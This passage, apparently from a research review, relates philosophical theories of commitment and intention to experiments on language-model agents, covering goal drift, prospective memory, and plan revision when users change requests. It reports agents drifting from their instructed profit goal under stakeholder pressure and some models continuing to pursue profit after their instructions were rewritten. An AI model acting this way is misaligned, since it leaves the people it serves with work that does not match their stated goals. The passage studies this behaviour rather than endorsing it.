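So far the question has been whether commitment *causes* certain behaviour. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the word in another sense. He distinguished having a commitment from living up to it, which he called performance, and he was mainly interested in beliefs. Someone who fully believes that every shop in the street closes at five, and that the bakery is a shop in the street, is committed to believing that the bakery closes at five. She has this commitment even if she has never put the two beliefs together, or turns up at six by mistake, just as someone who breaks a vow has still taken it. But she ought to do better if she can.

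Levi's view helps with the problem of logical omniscience in the logics of intention. He would treat these logics as describing what agents are committed to believing, so it is no objection that real agents believe less than that.

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether an agent has a commitment. A person who resolves to phone a colleague and then forgets has failed to live up to a commitment, but an observer who saw only that they didn't call could not tell that they had ever made one. The 30% of players who switched restaurants may have been committed and changed their minds, or may never have settled on a restaurant. An agent can also do exactly what a commitment would require without having one. A robot might have dinner ready at seven every day only because it works out afresh each afternoon that cooking is best. It would not cook on a day when another option scored slightly higher.

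Some philosophers have recently argued that commitment in this normative sense requires the ability to reflect on one's own reasoning. An agent committed to a standard must be able to treat a departure from it as a mistake, which requires comparing its own reasoning with the standard. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees reliably, but if it lets the room get cold, only the people in the room can regard this as a failure.

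This seems too demanding as an account of every kind of commitment. The four-year-olds who stuck with their kitten probably did not examine their reasoning first. A robot can also store intentions and use them to screen its options without examining its reasoning, and Bratman's theory requires no more than that. The argument is more convincing for promises and claims, where others expect an agent to recognise and correct its mistakes.

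If the argument is correct, an agent's behaviour after a lapse is the most informative. A robot that forgot to start dinner might find the omission in its records, work out which step of its reasoning had failed and correct it. This would not be conclusive evidence of commitment, because a designer could program the robot to apologise and start cooking whenever dinner was late, without having it assess its own reasoning. An observer would have to examine how the robot arrived at the correction to tell the two cases apart.

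## Commitment and revision in language-model agents

Many recent software agents run on a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model reads its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its earlier actions, then writes some reasoning and chooses an action. A surrounding program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop has no built-in store of intentions, so if such a household assistant decides at noon to order food at two, it needs another way to keep that decision until then.

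The decision might be in the text, as an instruction or a line of reasoning. It might be in an external record that the surrounding program keeps, such as a to-do list. Or it might be in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. Activations alone cannot carry the decision from noon to two, because the model computes them from whatever text it is given. But they may show when the model has reached a decision within one stretch of reasoning.

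*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends putting a language model inside the older kind of design. The model may draft plans, but the surrounding program adopts them, and it reopens them only in response to a trigger such as new evidence or a failed precondition. These triggers act as Bratman's filter override. Most of the experiments below test agents without such a program, or with only part of one.

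### When a model settles on an action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when a model settles on its next move. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move at once. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changed.

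Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, after changing six times on average. In 753 of these decisions, the text also contained a stated choice. The preference had almost always settled before this statement, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) similarly defines commitment as the point where a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable. This is a weak sense of the word, since a preference can stay the same simply because nothing has disturbed it. Bratman's traveller, by contrast, keeps to his plan even when some alternatives look slightly better. A closer test of Bratman's kind of commitment would follow the restaurant experiments and offer the model a slightly better move after it had settled.

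Other researchers try to read a model's decisions directly from its activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model begins reasoning, probes can detect which action it will choose. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes the name of a possible answer, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe might therefore detect the next word rather than a decision.

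Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice. When they replaced its reasoning with text from a different decision, the forced move followed the new text. Editing the activations gave them much less control. They may have edited the wrong activations, but in this model the written reasoning seems to have influenced the action more than any internal state they could find.

### Settling too soon

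An agent that settles early may ignore evidence that should have changed its mind. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call this premature commitment and looked for signs of it in activations. They gave the model Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions that it had to answer by searching for documents, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. At the fourth step of each run they recorded a list of 8,192 activations, *h*, from the middle of the network. Their measure for a question is

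similarity = average of cos(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The idea is that if ten runs have reached nearly the same internal state, the model has probably settled on one approach. Mehta and Datta compared this measure with how much the number of steps varied across the ten runs.

Behaviour varied less when activations were more similar (a correlation of −0.35). It was about a quarter as variable on the 25% of questions with the most similar activations as on the 25% with the least similar. Two other models showed the same pattern, and Llama showed it more strongly on another set of questions (−0.83).

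Mehta and Datta's own checks suggest that similarity of activations mostly doesn't show commitment. Runs that have retrieved the same documents will have similar activations because they have read the same text. The overlap in what the runs had read predicted their variability better than the activations did (−0.63), and once they controlled for this overlap, the activations added almost nothing. On the harder half of the questions, the relationship disappeared. Activations were about as similar on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer as on those it usually got right.

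Suppose ten copies of the household robot all set out for the northern shop because they have read the same sign. They agree, but we don't know whether any of them would turn round on hearing that the shop had closed. Showing that a commitment was premature would require giving an agent evidence against its approach and seeing it carry on regardless. Mehta and Datta say that their experiments did not do this. Their measure tracks whether repeated runs have become stable, which could still help decide which questions need more runs or a human check.

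They also told the agent, after its third step, to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour varied 28% less than when they inserted filler text of the same length, but the filler had made the agent somewhat more variable than usual. Compared with an ordinary agent, the reduction was only 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction. Accuracy did not improve either way.

### Losing a goal and inheriting one

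Over a long task, a model may gradually stop pursuing the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm, over histories of more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent they tested drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure from competing goals.

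Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The agent had instructions to maximise profit, but received news and messages from stakeholders urging it to reduce emissions. They measured drift roughly as the share of money the agent invested against its instructed goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed practically no drift.

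The researchers then had the newer models continue from a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

An agent's history can also make it too persistent. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did the version of Claude that reasons at length.

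A tendency to continue the pattern in the text would explain both why an agent abandons its goal in one test and why it clings to its goal in the other, although these look like opposite faults. Arike and colleagues had already identified this pattern-matching as a main cause of drift. If this explanation is right, strengthening a model's tendency to persist could make things worse whenever its history contains mistakes.

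Agents can fail on long tasks for reasons other than a full context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Some runs went badly wrong and rarely recovered, with no clear connection to the window filling up. The survey also warns that compressing an agent's history to save space can silently erase some of it.

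Departing from the original goal is not always a fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence. The logics of intention imply that dropping a goal is acceptable if a condition for dropping it has been met. Menon and colleagues could apply this test because they had written the conditions themselves, but ordinary instructions rarely include such conditions.

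### When users change their minds

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied agents that receive new instructions mid-task. They took 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum, and split each request into two messages. The first was incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. The second, usually sent 60% of the way through the task, added, corrected or removed something.

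When the later message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. The three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. The baseline agent never got the second message, so these figures do not show how many failures the interruption caused. The agent might have failed some of the tasks even if it had received the whole request at the start.

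In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the terms of the older theory, it had reconsidered but not revised. A successful agent changed the form and had the website recalculate the route before answering.

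### Keeping intentions in an external record

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right time in the future. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a test of this for language models. The agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing everyday activities while deciding whether any earlier task is now due. Some tasks depend on the clock, or on an inbox the agent has to think of checking. The user reschedules, replaces or cancels others. The score is

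F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + false alarms + misses)

If ten tasks are due and the agent does eight of them, plus four that are not due, its score is 16/(16 + 4 + 2), or 73%.

The best setup that Liu and Gabriel report let the agent switch on regular reminders to check its surroundings, and scored 65.1%. Keeping a to-do list in the text scored 62.8%, with the fewest false alarms of the competitive setups. Agents that caught more of the due tasks often did so by acting too readily. *TriggerBench* (2026) found a similar gap between remembering and acting. With 100,000 tokens of text, models could still recall information almost perfectly when asked, but were much worse at acting on it unprompted.

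Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, move the intentions into a database. Each record contains a trigger, an action and a status. At every step the system does four things:

1. The model turns any new commitments in the text into records.
2. It checks whether the new text reschedules, replaces or cancels an existing intention, and the program changes the record.
3. The program sets aside intentions that cannot be due yet.
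4. The model looks up any missing information, such as whether an email has arrived, and chooses what to do now. The program marks those intentions as done.

For the household assistant, one record might change like this:

| What the user asks for | Trigger | Action | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredients ordered at two | 2pm | Order ingredients | Pending |
| The order to go in an hour later | 3pm | Order ingredients | Pending |
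| A takeaway instead | 3pm | Order a takeaway | Pending |
| No dinner after all | 3pm | Order a takeaway | Cancelled |

Zhao and Wu compared their store with ordinary memory systems, which save notes and retrieve those that seem relevant. The scores on PM-Bench were:

| Model | No store | Best ordinary memory | Store of intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
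| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% |

The smallest model gained the most, as expected if a store of intentions makes up for limited computation. The evidence on revision is more limited, because the simulated week contains only nine rescheduled or replaced tasks. DeepSeek-Chat's miss rate on these corresponds to five misses without the store and two with it, while Gemma-E2B still missed seven with the store.

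In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stores a goal without fixing the action in advance. It stores each goal with links to the messages that gave rise to it and, if there is one, a condition for acting on it. When something relevant happens, the agent can act, look for more information or wait. It deletes a one-off intention after acting on it, or after learning that the user has achieved or withdrawn the goal. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system raised the score on PM-Bench from 52% to 76%.

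Bei and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Deleting all pending intentions at each new event lowered the score by only about two points, perhaps because the agent could still read the earlier conversation. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered the score by more than eight points and more than doubled the false alarms. So being able to look up where each intention came from seems to have mattered more than keeping a list of intentions.

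Deleting an intention after acting on it is also riskier than following Cohen and Levesque's rule, under which an agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it. If the assistant orders the food and the shop never receives the order, the assistant will have dropped the intention without getting dinner.

Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, proposes a chatbot with a queue of future messages but reports no measurements. Some entries in the queue contain a prepared message, while others only set a time to decide whether to say anything, like the gaps in Bratman's partial plans. When an entry falls due, the model must confirm, change or cancel it, so the chatbot does not wish someone luck with an interview that has been cancelled. Unlike Bratman's traveller, this chatbot reconsiders every intention before acting on it. That makes sense if checking takes little effort and a stale message would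 be embarrassing, but it gives the earlier decision very little weight.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, reports apparently the clearest evidence for an external store. An agent played a puzzle game while ordinary code kept its plan and reminded it what to do next. The agent never abandoned the plan with the store, but did so at essentially every step without it. However, the agent without the store never saw the plan that Arjmandi scored it against, so it could hardly have followed it. The comparison also covers only one game and two usable runs without the store, and the agent completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs.

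### Keep, patch or discard

An agent cannot tell from a record of future actions what to do with work it has already done. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) models a plan as a network of steps, each with a sub-goal, a stored result and a record of the resources already spent on it. Some steps use the results of others. These results are commitments to claims, since the agent treats a result such as "these hotels are in the city centre" as settled and relies on it in later steps.

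Suppose an agent has searched for hotels and filtered them by location, then by rating. It must now decide whether to keep each result, patch it with little work, or discard it.

| What the user says | Search | Location filter | Rating filter | What comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the reviews too | Keep | Keep | Keep | Add a step that reads reviews |
| Never mind the fancy options | Keep | Keep | Drop | Patch the planned ranking to cover more hotels |
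| Somewhere near the airport instead | Keep | Discard | Discard | Filter by location and rating again |

The airport is the difficult case because the rating filter has produced a list of well-rated hotels in the wrong part of town, yet the filter looks unaffected because the user still wants the same rating.

Chowdhury adapts the AGM postulates to define a good response to a new request. The two conditions that matter most here are that the agent reuses only results that are still valid, which makes the response safe, and that the new plan uses the fewest resources needed to meet the request. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can always meet both conditions if its only inputs are what the user required of a single step and whether that requirement has changed.

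The proof compares two plans in which the step looks identical. Applied to the hotels, it goes like this:

1. In one plan the agent filters by rating first and by location afterwards. When the user asks for the airport, the well-rated hotels are still a valid list, and the cheapest response is to keep it.
2. In the other plan the agent filters by location first. The list of well-rated hotels now contains only hotels in the centre, so keeping it would be a mistake.
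3. In both plans the user's requirement for the rating filter is the same and has not changed. A rule that sees nothing else must give the same answer in both.
4. If the answer is "keep", the rule is unsafe in the second plan. If it is "patch" or "discard", the rule wastes work in the first.

This result applies to any judge with such a narrow view, however intelligent. The remedy is to record which of the user's requirements each step relied on, directly or through earlier steps. The model then only has to identify what the user has changed. Ordinary code follows the links from that requirement, marks every result that depends on it and finds the plan that finishes the task with the least work. Chowdhury proves that this method meets all the postulates if the model identifies the change correctly, the record is complete and the code can find that plan.

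The main test used 1,080 changes to travel-planning tasks. With the correct classification, the method cost 43% less than starting again and always gave a correct result. Keeping everything gave a correct result only 67% of the time. When GPT-4o judged each step separately, it made no unsafe choices but achieved only 44% of the possible savings. When it classified the change once, it achieved all of the savings if the change followed a template and 90% if the wording was more natural.

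Chowdhury also built 188 artificial plans with more complicated links between steps. The table gives the share of possible savings each model recovered and, in brackets, the number of outdated results it wrongly reused.

| Model | Judges each step alone | Also knows the state of the steps feeding it | Classifies the change once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
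| GPT-4o-mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

In the middle column, the models had enough information to make the best choice every time, so their mistakes came from reasoning. These three models are now old, and newer ones might do much better there. Even a better model would still have the problem in the first column, where the information is missing. Step-by-step judgement worked well in a third set of tasks, where the goal was a checklist. GPT-4o judged each item separately and recovered 98.5% of the savings, with one unsafe choice in 150 tasks.

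The changes of mind were also artificial. They came from templates or a model's paraphrases, and real users are often vaguer or change several things at once. The method also needs a complete record of what depends on what. If a step might have a missing link, the agent can stay safe by assuming that the step depends on everything, but it then discards more work. Some actions also have effects that discarding a result cannot undo. For example, marking a room booking in the city centre as out of date does not cancel it.

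### What the older theory got right and what it missed

Bratman's argument for storing intentions separately holds up fairly well, especially for small models. Chowdhury's record of requirements also resembles the records of reasons and assumptions that researchers proposed decades ago for repairing plans. The older theory is less helpful in explaining how an agent notices that one of its rules applies.

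Cohen and Levesque's agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested whether language models form such beliefs. They wrote 50 planning tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden formal model. Across four models and 1,800 attempts, the agents recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks, though they almost never gave up on a possible one. When the agents had to act step by step, they changed the state far more often than they checked it.

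An agent that never notices its goal is impossible does not break Cohen and Levesque's rule, though it behaves like Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent. The models in this study were not the strongest available, so the figure may be much higher for current ones. A higher figure would not close the gap in the theory, because the logics specify what an agent should do with its beliefs but not how it forms them.

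Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes the related complaint that a lasting intention does not determine when the agent should act on it, wait or ask. Singh made a similar objection to Cohen and Levesque's theorem about success, and the scores on PM-Bench suggest that the problem is also large in practice.

The logics also assume that an agent's goals, beliefs and actions fit together more closely than they do in language models. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents recognised that they should now maximise profit and put new money into profitable shares, but kept the environmental shares they already held. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their model, when asked separately, correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, but still chose to walk into it.

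The older theorists seem to have least expected that an agent could take on a commitment by reading about it. In their models, an intention comes from the agent's own deliberation or from a request it has accepted. A language model can pick up a goal from a history that another model wrote, without deciding anything, and the same history can lead it to keep following an abandoned plan after the user has changed the request.

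One of Chowdhury's smaller experiments suggests a remedy. In 120 runs with GPT-5, the agent had done part of a task when the request changed. If it kept its work and its full message history, it succeeded 11% of the time, no better than starting again. If it kept the work but replaced the history with a short statement of what it had done and what remained, it succeeded 52% of the time. Somebody still has to write that statement, and an assistant that left out the user's nut allergy could order a meal containing nuts.
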